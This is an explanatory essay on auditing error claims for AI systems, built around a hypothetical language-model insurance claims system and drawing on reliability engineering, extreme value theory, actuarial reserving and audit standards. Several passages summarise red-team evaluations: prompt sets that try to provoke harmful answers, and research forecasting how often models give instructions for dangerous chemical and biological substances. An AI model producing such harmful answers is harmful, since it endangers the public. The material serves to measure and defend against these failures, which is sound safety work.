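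Sekwenz and colleagues recommend stratifying the sample by language, country and type of content, with at least two people judging each item and a team of experts settling disagreements. This would be a clear improvement, but the number of items to judge grows quickly. To show an error rate of at most 2% in each of the EU's 24 official languages, an auditor would need 24 error-free samples of 149 items, or 3,576 items in total, for a single type of content.

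### Error bars for language models

For the claims system, the population is the list of claims that customers filed. A general-purpose language model has no agreed population. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same model very differently, so an overall average may describe neither group well.

The error rate also depends on whether it is averaged over messages or users. Suppose 1% of users send half of all messages, and the model gets 4% of their messages wrong but only 1% of everyone else's. The error rate is then 2.5% per message but about 1% averaged across users. A company could honestly report either figure, so it has to specify which one it means in the claim being audited.

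A model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, does not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Benchmark designers may choose questions because they are hard, easy to grade or already available, and they rarely draw them at random from a record of what people ask. An error bar on the score can only indicate how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and can tune their models to them. The insurer's auditor would learn more from checking 149 randomly drawn claims than from testing the system on thousands of general medical questions.

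Random variation between runs is another source of error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each test prompt 20 times through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and had a larger model judge the answers. A single run agreed with the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took three runs per prompt, so the paper recommends at least three.

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs is sensible for classifying individual prompts, but it can conceal a serious problem. A prompt that produces a harmful answer in 9 of 20 runs still counts as safe. An auditor who wants to know how often customers receive a bad decision should usually use extra runs to test new cases, because each customer gets only one run and a new case reveals more about the overall rate than a repeat does.

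Some recent evaluations use the same exact bounds as auditors. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 error-free trials are enough to show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. It also suggests adding trials only while a pass still looks achievable, rather than committing to 10,000 at the start. This saves work, but the auditor then needs a bound that accounts for checking the results repeatedly, such as the betting test.

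Developers' own reports are often harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published results in which a model had few or no successes at some task of concern. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted the tasks the model solved at least once in 30 attempts, and a Gemini report used between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. An auditor can't simply put these numbers into the formula for n independent cases. A reported 0% with no sample size is even less useful, since it could mean none in 20 (an upper bound of 14%) or none in 2,000 (an upper bound of 0.15%). It could also be a small number rounded down. The paper looked at only one early result per developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

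Finding no errors may be weak evidence even when the sample size is known. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the error-free formula to public sets of prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gave harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and a 59% chance on AdvBench's 520. A perfect score on AdvBench shows only that the rate is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on prompts of that kind. It would take about 3,000 prompts to reduce that model's chance of a perfect score to 5%, and the largest set the paper reviewed had 2,100.

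## Assessing failures too rare to sample

To support Claim B by sampling alone, an auditor would need about 300,000 error-free decisions. The claims system takes three years to make that many, and the insurer will probably have changed the language model by then. An auditor who can't wait has to combine a smaller sample with either evidence from outside the test or an assumption about how the system behaves in cases nobody has seen.

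### How far direct testing can go

Engineers ran into this limit in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

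Some engineers hoped to extrapolate reliability from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

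Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for a system that has never failed. Suppose that the failure rate is constant and the assessor starts with no opinion about it. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). So after 100,000 decisions without failure, the chance that the next 100,000 will also be free of failures is only 50%. After 300,000, the chance of no failures in the next 100,000 is 75%.

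Claim B is far less strict than the aviation standard. The assessors can also skip the approvals, since only a refusal can be wrongful. The insurer can run the last three years' claims through the current version, perhaps in a few days. If the system refuses 15% of them, the assessors have 45,000 refusals to judge. At 15 minutes each, this would take one person about six years, which is expensive but not impossible. However, old claims contain no new illnesses or treatments, and the assessors could turn a failed test into a pass by overlooking a single wrongful refusal. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar change in safety-critical software, where cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible and the limiting doubt is now often whether to trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs are correct.

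### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. The developer may have built good systems before, or an engineer may have proved that a safety mechanism works. But a good record is weaker evidence than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for an assessor who starts with no opinion. If ten earlier systems from the same developer all met their targets, the formula gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will too. This figure assumes that the new system is of the same kind as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software.

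Conservative Bayesian inference uses earlier evidence without claiming too much for it. The assessor makes only a partial statement, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is at or below some target, rather than giving a probability to every possible rate. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one least favourable to the claim that the rate is within a given limit. If the test produces no failures, that distribution puts the 90% exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the limit.

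Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An earlier RAND Corporation analysis, using classical statistics, had required 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

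The same calculation for Claim B, with a target of 1 wrongful refusal in 10 million decisions, gives these figures:

| Confidence before testing that the system meets the target | Error-free decisions needed for 95% confidence in Claim B |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |

Well-founded 90% confidence would therefore cut the test from three years of decisions to nine months, but it is hard to see where an insurer would get it. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The insurer could build something similar, such as a fixed rule that sends every refusal of hospital treatment to a doctor, but the auditor would then be relying mostly on the rule and the doctor. The method also never supports a limit stricter than the target,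 however long the test, because the assessor has stated no grounds for believing in one.

All these calculations treat the decisions as independent, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the earlier evidence is weak and tests may be correlated, a cautious assessor can become less confident as successes accumulate. This can happen because a system whose failures come in clusters can run for a very long time without failing and still have too high a failure rate overall. A better system with independent failures would probably have failed at least once by then, so a very long run without failures begins to suggest that the system is the worse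 kind.

Poor records can also mislead. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors using such data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. The insurer's error log should therefore separate wrongful refusals from wrongful approvals. The same paper cites methods for carrying evidence over from one version of a car to the next, but some of them assume that the change was an improvement, which is often in doubt for a language model.

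### The 1-in-200-year loss

Insurers must estimate the size of rare losses every year. Under Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers, each insurer estimates the loss it has only a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding in a year. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, formally defines this as the "Value-at-Risk" at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. To confirm such an estimate from experience alone, with 95% confidence, an insurer would need about 600 years without a larger loss, with no change in its business or the economy.

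Insurers use models instead, and their estimates depend heavily on which model they choose. *Difficult Risks and Capital Models* (Frankland, Eshun and colleagues, 2013) describes actuaries fitting several standard curves to the same history of British share prices. The estimated 1-in-200-year fall was 75% with one curve and below 35% with another. Since the data were the same, more careful bookkeeping would not have narrowed the range.

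The working party also describes two cases from the 2008 financial crisis. The American insurer AIG put its 1-in-2,000-year loss at no more than $19.5 billion, then lost more than five times as much. The financial group Fortis put its 1-in-3,333-year loss at €17.6 billion and lost €28 billion. If losses followed a bell curve, Fortis's loss would have been a 1-in-40-million-year event. More likely, the models left out risks that turned out to matter. The working party picked these firms because they needed rescuing, so the two cases don't show how often capital models fail.

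### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the standard mathematics for estimating events more extreme than any in the data. Early work looked at the largest value in each block of time, such as a year's highest flood. According to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), attention turned in the early 1970s to all the values above a threshold. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied that method to large fire losses in Denmark, to help reinsurers price cover for the very largest claims. It works as follows:

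1. Choose a high threshold, and keep only the cases above it. The excess is the amount by which a case exceeds the threshold.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. Theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like.
3. Multiply the share of cases above the threshold by the fitted chance that an excess is larger than the amount of interest.

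The distribution has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ. The chance that an excess is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/σ) if the shape is 0. The scale stretches the distribution, and the shape controls how quickly very large excesses become rarer. Suppose that 1% of cases exceed the threshold, the scale is 1, and the auditor wants to know how often a case exceeds the threshold by more than 10.

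| Shape | Chance that an excess is larger than 10 | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3^(−5), or 0.41% | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 0 | e^(−10), or 0.0045% | about 4.5 in 10 million |
| −0.2 | 0, because no excess can be larger than 5 | none |

Moving the shape from 0.2 to 0 makes the event about 90 times rarer, and moving it to −0.2 makes the event impossible. The data may hardly distinguish these shapes, so the ninetyfold difference can depend on two or three unusual cases. If the auditor scores 10,000 cases, about 100 exceed the threshold. On average, about three of those excesses should be larger than 5 if the shape is 0.2, and about 0.7 if it is 0.

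A lower threshold gives the auditor more excesses, but the theory applies only approximately there, and ordinary cases start to influence the estimate of the extremes. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* says that a good fit to the available data should be balanced against the quality of the extrapolation. The auditor can also fix the shape in advance. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) sets it to 0 for simulated climate data because the results are so sensitive to it. Fixing the shape makes the estimate more stable, but in the example above it would also settle the ninetyfold question by assumption. An auditor who does this should also report the results for other plausible shapes.

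A more basic difficulty with software is that the theory assumes the largest values continue the pattern of the fairly large ones, as a huge fire is in many ways a bigger version of a large one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not when some measurable quantity gets too high. A decision in the claims system is also either right or wrong, so there is no quantity to compare with a threshold. To use the method at all, the auditor needs a score for how close each decision came to being a wrongful refusal.

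### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can supply such a score because it gives each possible answer a probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every ordinary test and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it. If a thousand queries all get safe answers, the researchers can still compare their elicitation probabilities and study how the highest one grows as they add queries.

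Their method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale that takes logarithms twice, and extends the line. In effect, when the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−4) and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^(−3), the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.69), or 2%, for 100,000.

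Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across four versions of Anthropic's Claude, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method produced them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

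The new forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes very wrong, and an auditor can't tell in advance which forecasts will miss badly.

Claim B is closest to what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of many answers shows the behaviour. This risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, at least one almost certainly will. Forecasts of aggregate risk based on 1,000 queries were wrong by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. With an error of that size, a claims system forecast to make 1 wrongful refusal in a million decisions could actually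 make 1 in 50,000, which would make Claim B false.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that is quick to compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled each query 100 or 500 times and checked the answers for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts depend on two assumptions. The first is that the straight line continues through the tail of the scores, which amounts to setting the shape parameter to 0. The second is that future queries resemble the test queries, an assumption that a new disease would violate for the insurer. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers or customers who find new uses for it, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries.

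Researchers have also tried to calculate the probability of a rare output directly. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For a specified distribution of inputs, they estimate how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) will be the model's most likely next token. Ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 billion billion.

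One approach searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than ordinary use would. Another works with the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. It splits each activation pattern into two parts and combines parts from different patterns, so that 1,000 real patterns yield a million artificial ones. This assumes the two parts vary independently.

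Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search often failed to find a suitable input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero, which an auditor could mistake for perfect safety. The recombination method tended to estimate too high. They propose a replacement called multilevel splitting, which starts with typical activation patterns, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one pattern in ten survives each round and it takes seven rounds to reach the token, the estimate is 1 in 10 million.

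The tests used small models with one, two and four layers, and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat recombination on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could win because it erred toward overestimates. That bias may suit an auditor worried about deaths, but it would also lead the auditor to fail some good systems.

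These methods are still a long way from Claim B. The auditor needs white-box access, and the varied copies may include activation patterns that no real letter would produce. The failure also has to be a single token. "Refuse" could be one, but refusals are common in the claims system, and the rare failure is a refusal in response to an urgent letter. Someone would have to describe the whole range of urgent letters before starting the calculation.

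### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

In a stress test, an insurer picks a bad scenario, such as a pandemic combined with a stock market crash, and works out whether it would survive. A reverse stress test starts with the insurer's failure and works back to the events that could cause it. Neither test estimates how likely its scenario is. Frankland and colleagues list stress testing as one remedy for risks that a capital model leaves out.

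Engineers, by contrast, can load a bridge with twice the expected traffic, and if it holds, they have good reason to trust it under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of load, and they consider stress testing more useful for finding bugs than for measuring reliability. The claims system, for example, might handle blurred ten-page letters and still fail on a clear one-page letter that describes a stroke in everyday words.

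Automated searches for harmful prompts have a similar weakness. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to happen in practice and miss important ones by searching the wrong prompts.

A reverse stress test can nevertheless greatly reduce the number of decisions the auditor must sample. Suppose the auditor starts from a wrongly refused stroke patient and concludes that the dangerous letters are those describing an urgent illness without any of the usual emergency words. If 500 of the 100,000 claims each year have such letters, and all wrongful refusals of urgent treatment come from this group, Claim B is true as long as the system wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 500 of them. About 1,500 error-free decisions on such letters would support Claim B with 95% confidence, whereas a sample of ordinary claims would need about 300,000.

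The saving depends on the assumption that all the failures are in one group. An error-free sample of 300 decisions from the remaining claims would still allow an error rate of 1% there, a thousand times the limit in Claim B. The auditor would also have to invent many of the 1,500 letters, since the insurer receives only 500 a year. To believe that nothing goes wrong elsewhere, the auditor needs an explanation of why the system fails on these letters and not on others, and sampling at this scale cannot replace it.

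### Failures that happen together

Insurance relies on pooling. If house fires are independent, the number of fires among a million houses is quite predictable, even though a fire in any one house is not. Copies of the same computer program share its faults, so their failures are not independent. Suppose that 50 insurers each have a 1% chance of a bad year for wrongful refusals. If the bad years are independent, the chance that ten or more insurers have one at the same time is less than 1 in 10 billion. If all 50 use the same language model, and faults in that model cause all the bad years, the chance is 1%. The average number of bad years is the same in both cases, so an auditor who looks at one insurer at a time would not notice the difference.

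Insurers call the build-up of such connected losses accumulation. Heath, Campbell and colleagues argue in *What is a 1-in-200?* (2009) that the definition of a 1-in-200-year loss has to allow for events that affect many parts of an insurer, or the whole insurance market, at once. Correlation figures alone don't determine how to allow for such events. Frankland and colleagues give the example of two uncorrelated products that each need £100 million of extra capital. One common method of combining these amounts gives about £141 million, and another gives £121 million. If the products always failed together, the total would be £200 million.

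Engineers have tried to make software failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Taking the majority output doesn't reduce the failure rate at all if the versions always fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

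Testing the whole system may not reveal that its versions tend to fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would expect a joint failure only about once in several billion hours.

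Littlewood and Strigini explain that separate development doesn't remove the dependence, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose the insurer has a second language model check the first, and each misreads 1% of letters. If every letter is equally difficult and the models err independently, both misread 1 letter in 10,000. If instead all the errors fall on the hardest 2% of letters, where each model is wrong half the time, both misread 1 letter in 200, 50 times as many, even though neither model influences the other.

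An auditor can look for common causes of failure without estimating any probabilities. The auditor can ask which insurers or departments use the same model, whether a supplier's update reaches all of them on the same day, and whether the backup procedure also depends on the model. Introducing updates gradually would limit how many patients a faulty version affects before somebody notices.

Shared models also have an advantage, because insurers can pool their evidence. If 50 insurers each decide 100,000 claims a year with the same version and the same instructions, together they make 300,000 decisions in about three weeks, soon enough to test Claim B before the next update. They would have to agree on what counts as urgent and share their records of wrongful refusals. The pooled evidence would apply to any one insurer only if its letters, policies and customers were similar enough to the others'.

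## Checking a figure that a model has produced

An insurer's accounts contain a claims reserve, the amount the insurer still expects to pay on claims from past years. As with pension costs, no document can confirm this figure. Sampling decisions doesn't help much, since the reserve is a single figure. Financial auditors must still give an opinion on it, and their rules for auditing estimates are accounting's closest precedent for checking a computation whose answer nobody can look up.

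### Three ways to audit an estimate

The international standard is ISA 540 (Revised), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2019. Australia uses the same text in the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 540 Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* (2018). The American equivalent is the PCAOB's *AS 2501*. Under both the international and American standards, the auditor can use the same three approaches, alone or in combination.

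The auditor can test how the company made the estimate by examining its method, data and significant assumptions. The PCAOB ordinarily treats an assumption as significant if a small change in it moves the estimate a lot, or if it is open to manipulation, rests on unobservable data, or depends on the company carrying out a plan. The AUASB considers testing the company's process suitable when, for example, the estimate covers many similar small items or last year's estimates proved accurate.

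An auditor who has less confidence in the company's process can build an independent estimate and compare it with the company's figure. The auditor may use a different model or the company's model with different assumptions. But the auditor has to test anything taken from the company, so an estimate built on the company's data is only partly independent.

The auditor can also check a figure against later events. If a company values its stock of a discontinued product at $3 million and sells all of it for $2 million a few weeks after the year end, the sale is better evidence of the stock's value than a model's estimate. This works only if the outcome is known before the auditor has to report and conditions haven't changed since the year end.

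An auditor's independent estimate may be a range. There is no misstatement if the company's figure lies inside it. Otherwise, the misstatement is the distance to the nearer end, so a company that reports 97 against a range of 105 to 130 has a misstatement of 8. The AUASB accepts that the range's width may be several times the materiality threshold, especially in insurance and banking, and says that the company's disclosures about the uncertainty then matter more. Accepting a wide range is honest about the uncertainty, but it also makes a very uncertain estimate hard for the auditor to reject.

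A company can bias a figure by choosing the most favourable end of the reasonable range for every assumption, and each choice will look acceptable by itself. The standards therefore tell auditors to look at the pattern of choices as well. Auditors have biases too, and the PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* (2025) warns that they may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that agrees with it. Writing down an independent estimate before seeing the company's would probably help.

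The international rules may change again. The IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) asked auditors, regulators and others whether they had trouble challenging management's judgments, especially when the inputs are complex or subjective. Repeated criticism from audit inspectors was one reason for the last revision.

### A reserve built from six numbers

Suppose an insurer has sold injury insurance for three years. The table gives its total payments so far on each year's claims, in millions of dollars.

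| Claims from | By the end of the 1st year | By the end of the 2nd year | By the end of the 3rd year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Year two | 110 | 168 | |
| Year three | 120 | | |

Actuaries often fill in the blanks with the chain-ladder method, which assumes that each year's claims grow in the same proportions. Between the first and second columns, payments grew by a factor of (150 + 168) / (100 + 110), or 1.514. Between the second and third, they grew by a factor of 165 / 150, or 1.10. For simplicity, we assume that payments stop after the third column.

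Year two's claims should then reach 168 × 1.10 = 184.8, which leaves 16.8 to pay. Year three's should reach 120 × 1.514 × 1.10 = 199.9, which leaves 79.9. The reserve is the sum, about $97 million.

An auditor who only recomputes the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with this figure, but the factor of 1.10 comes from a single observation, the growth of year one's claims from 150 to 165. If the factor were 1.20, the reserve would be about $132 million, or 36% more. The other factor is safer because it is based on two years, which gave 1.50 and 1.527. Using either one alone would only move the reserve to $95 million or $98 million.

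The next year's payments would settle the matter, but they arrive long after the auditor has signed. An independent estimate from the same table would share the same weakness, so the auditor needs outside information, such as the experience of other insurers. If that information supports any factor from 1.05 to 1.20, the auditor's range runs from $79 million to $132 million. The insurer's $97 million falls well inside that range and passes, even though the range is more than five times as wide as a materiality threshold of $10 million.

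A control such as a second person's review of the spreadsheet may well catch a wrong formula, but it can't establish that claims will grow by 10%. The AUASB similarly says that tests of controls may suit a complex estimate, but that the auditor may need to concentrate on direct tests when an estimate depends heavily on management's judgment.

### How insurers and banks validate their models

Insurers and banks have their own procedures for checking models. EIOPA's *Validation standards* requires an EU insurer that calculates its capital with its own model to validate the model regularly. The validators must be free from the influence of those responsible for the model, according to EIOPA's *Model validation process*. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers similar topics for American banks. An outside auditor can test this validation work as a control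 and can also borrow its techniques.

Data checks come first. Suppose a clerk left an $8 million payment out of year one's last figure, which should be 173 instead of 165. The second factor should then be 1.153, and the reserve should be $115 million. The $8 million error makes the reserve nearly $19 million too low because the method applies that cell's growth rate to all the later claims. Comparing the table with the bank statements would reveal the error.

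Conceptual soundness means that the method suits the problem. The chain-ladder method assumes that the insurer keeps paying claims at the same pace. Suppose that the insurer hired more staff in year three and paid $12 million of claims that it would previously have paid a year later. The 120 is then partly the result of faster payment, but the method projects from it as if the pace had not changed. Without the speed-up, the figure would have been 108, the final total would be about 180, and the reserve should be $77 million instead of $97 million. The spreadsheet doesn't show the speed-up, but the auditor can learn of it by talking to the claims department.

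In replication, someone rebuilds the calculation separately and compares the answers. Pension funds sometimes hire a second actuary to repeat a valuation from the raw membership records. Suppose a pension pays $10,000 at the end of each year for 20 years. At 5% interest, it is worth about $124,600 today. If the fund's program is wrongly set to count each payment at the start of the year, it will give $130,900, and the second actuary will notice the 5% difference. A mistake in a formula can make every result wrong by the same proportion, and the results may look plausible until someone calculates them another way.

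Replication with the same assumptions can't test those assumptions. If both actuaries use 5% interest, they will agree on $124,600, although the pension would be worth $135,900 at 4%. Their agreement means that the program follows its specification, which is useful to know but much less than readers may suppose.

A sensitivity test changes an assumption and measures the effect on the result, as with the move from 1.10 to 1.20. Under EIOPA's *Validation tools*, an insurer that finds that a key assumption has a large effect on its capital requirement must be able to explain why the effect is so large and how it allows for this in its decisions. The test shows which assumptions matter, but somebody still has to find evidence about which values are realistic.

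EIOPA also requires insurers to check how much a model's output varies when they run it repeatedly on the same data. This matters for models that simulate many possible years at random. If a capital model simulates 10,000 years, it estimates the 1-in-200-year loss from roughly the 50th-largest loss. The number of simulated years beyond the true 1-in-200 point typically differs from 50 by about 7, so the estimate from one run may be the true 1-in-175-year loss and the estimate from another the 1-in-233-year loss. The insurer can reduce this variation by simulating more years.

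### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Back-testing compares a model's past forecasts with the outcomes. The chain-ladder method predicted that in the next year the insurer would pay $16.8 million on year two's claims and $61.7 million on year three's, or $78.5 million in all. Suppose it pays $22 million and $59 million, or $81 million in all. The total is only 3% above the forecast, but payments on year two's claims are 31% above theirs, and that forecast depended on the doubtful factor. EIOPA requires insurers to test single outputs as well as totals, which helps reveal errors that cancel out in the total.

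Financial auditors must do something similar under ISA 540 by reviewing how last year's estimates turned out. They do this to find where this year's estimates may go wrong, not to blame management for judgments that were reasonable at the time.

Back-testing needs many outcomes to be convincing. A bank's trading desk produces one every day, so the bank can test a value-at-risk model, which estimates a loss that the desk should exceed on, say, only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed the estimate 2.5 times on average. If the bank rejects the model when this happens on 6 or more days, it will reject a correct model about 4% of the time. But if losses really exceed the estimate on 2% of days, the model will still pass about 62% of the time. An insurer's capital model gets only one outcome a year, so EU law requires insurers to compare its forecasts with all relevant new information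 as well as with losses.

Attribution goes further and explains why the result differed from the forecast. EIOPA's *Profit and loss attribution* requires insurers to review the causes of profits and losses in each major business unit at least once a year, and to show how the risk categories in the model explain them. The insurer started with a reserve of $96.7 million, paid $81 million and still needs $20.8 million for year three's claims, so it has lost about $5.1 million.

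| Cause | Effect on profit, $ million |
|---|---|
| Higher payments than expected on year two's claims | −5.2 |
| Lower payments than expected on year three's claims, and a lower forecast of what remains | +3.0 |
| Rise in the second factor from 1.10 to 1.116, now that there are two observations | −2.9 |
| Total | −5.1 |

If the accounts showed a loss of $9 million on these claims, almost $4 million of it would be unexplained. The cause might be something outside the model, such as legal fees. A model can forecast the total fairly well for a few years and still leave out something important, and attribution may reveal the omission before the losses get large.

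Regulators disagree about how useful profit and loss attribution is. According to PwC's *PRA finalises new Solvency UK framework*, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has removed it from model validation. Insurers must instead explain each year why their capital requirement changed, which the regulator considers more efficient and closer to what insurers already do. This explanation is better at detecting the effects of a changed model, but it is a weaker test of the model against what actually happened, because it compares the model with its own earlier output.

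### A risk model that passed its review

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's chief investment office held the position and had recently adopted a new value-at-risk model. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes the bank's own report, which partly blamed a spreadsheet formula error that lowered the estimated risk.

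The magazine CFO reports that an internal group reviewing the model found that the bank calculated the figure on spreadsheets, and called the process "error prone". A risk committee approved the model all the same, and the bank never upgraded its computers to automate the calculation. The reviewers had correctly identified the danger, but they apparently lacked a full independent replication, which could have identified a specific error in the figure.

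Other checks might have caught the problem. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investor site's summary of the Senate investigation, says the new model cut the measured risk by 50% overnight. An analysis of change would have shown that the drop came from the new model and not from safer investments, and somebody would have had to justify it. The summary also says that a different risk model indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, and that a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". An investor site is a weak source for these details, but they are consistent with the bank's account of an office whose risk managers had little power.

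CFO reports that some of those managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who have the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. At JPMorgan, people with expertise spotted the model's weakness, but their expertise was not enough to stop its use. An auditor who reads a validation report should therefore check what happened to each of its criticisms.

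### The bank guidance and generative AI

US bank regulators first issued joint guidance on model risk management in 2011. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation, documentation and new organisational structures, and banks complained that examiners applied it too rigidly. On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced it with a shorter, less specific version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance.

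It also defines a model more narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count, but a bank might decide that something like the chain-ladder table doesn't, even though its forecast could be wrong by a third.

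The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the regulators consider these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers older kinds of AI, so a bank can follow it when using a conventional machine-learning model to score loan applicants, but can't rely on it directly when using a language model to read the applicants' letters. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that even the most mature discipline of risk management has left these systems out.

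Despite the exclusion, the Federal Reserve still expects a bank's general risk management to determine suitable controls for language models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. Admitting that the old methods may not fit is probably better than extending them by default, but it leaves banks and their auditors to work out for themselves which methods do fit.

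### What works on a language model

The claims system described earlier is easier to audit than a reserve in one respect. Nobody knows today what an injury claim will finally cost, but two assessors can already read a doctor's letter and the policy and decide whether a refusal was right. The auditor can therefore get an independent estimate of most individual decisions, and the samples discussed earlier consist of such estimates. Where the policy is unclear, several decisions may be defensible, and the auditor should count a decision as an error only if it is indefensible. The insurer could still bias the decisions, for example by telling the system to take the stricter reading of every unclear term, so the auditor should look at those readings together.

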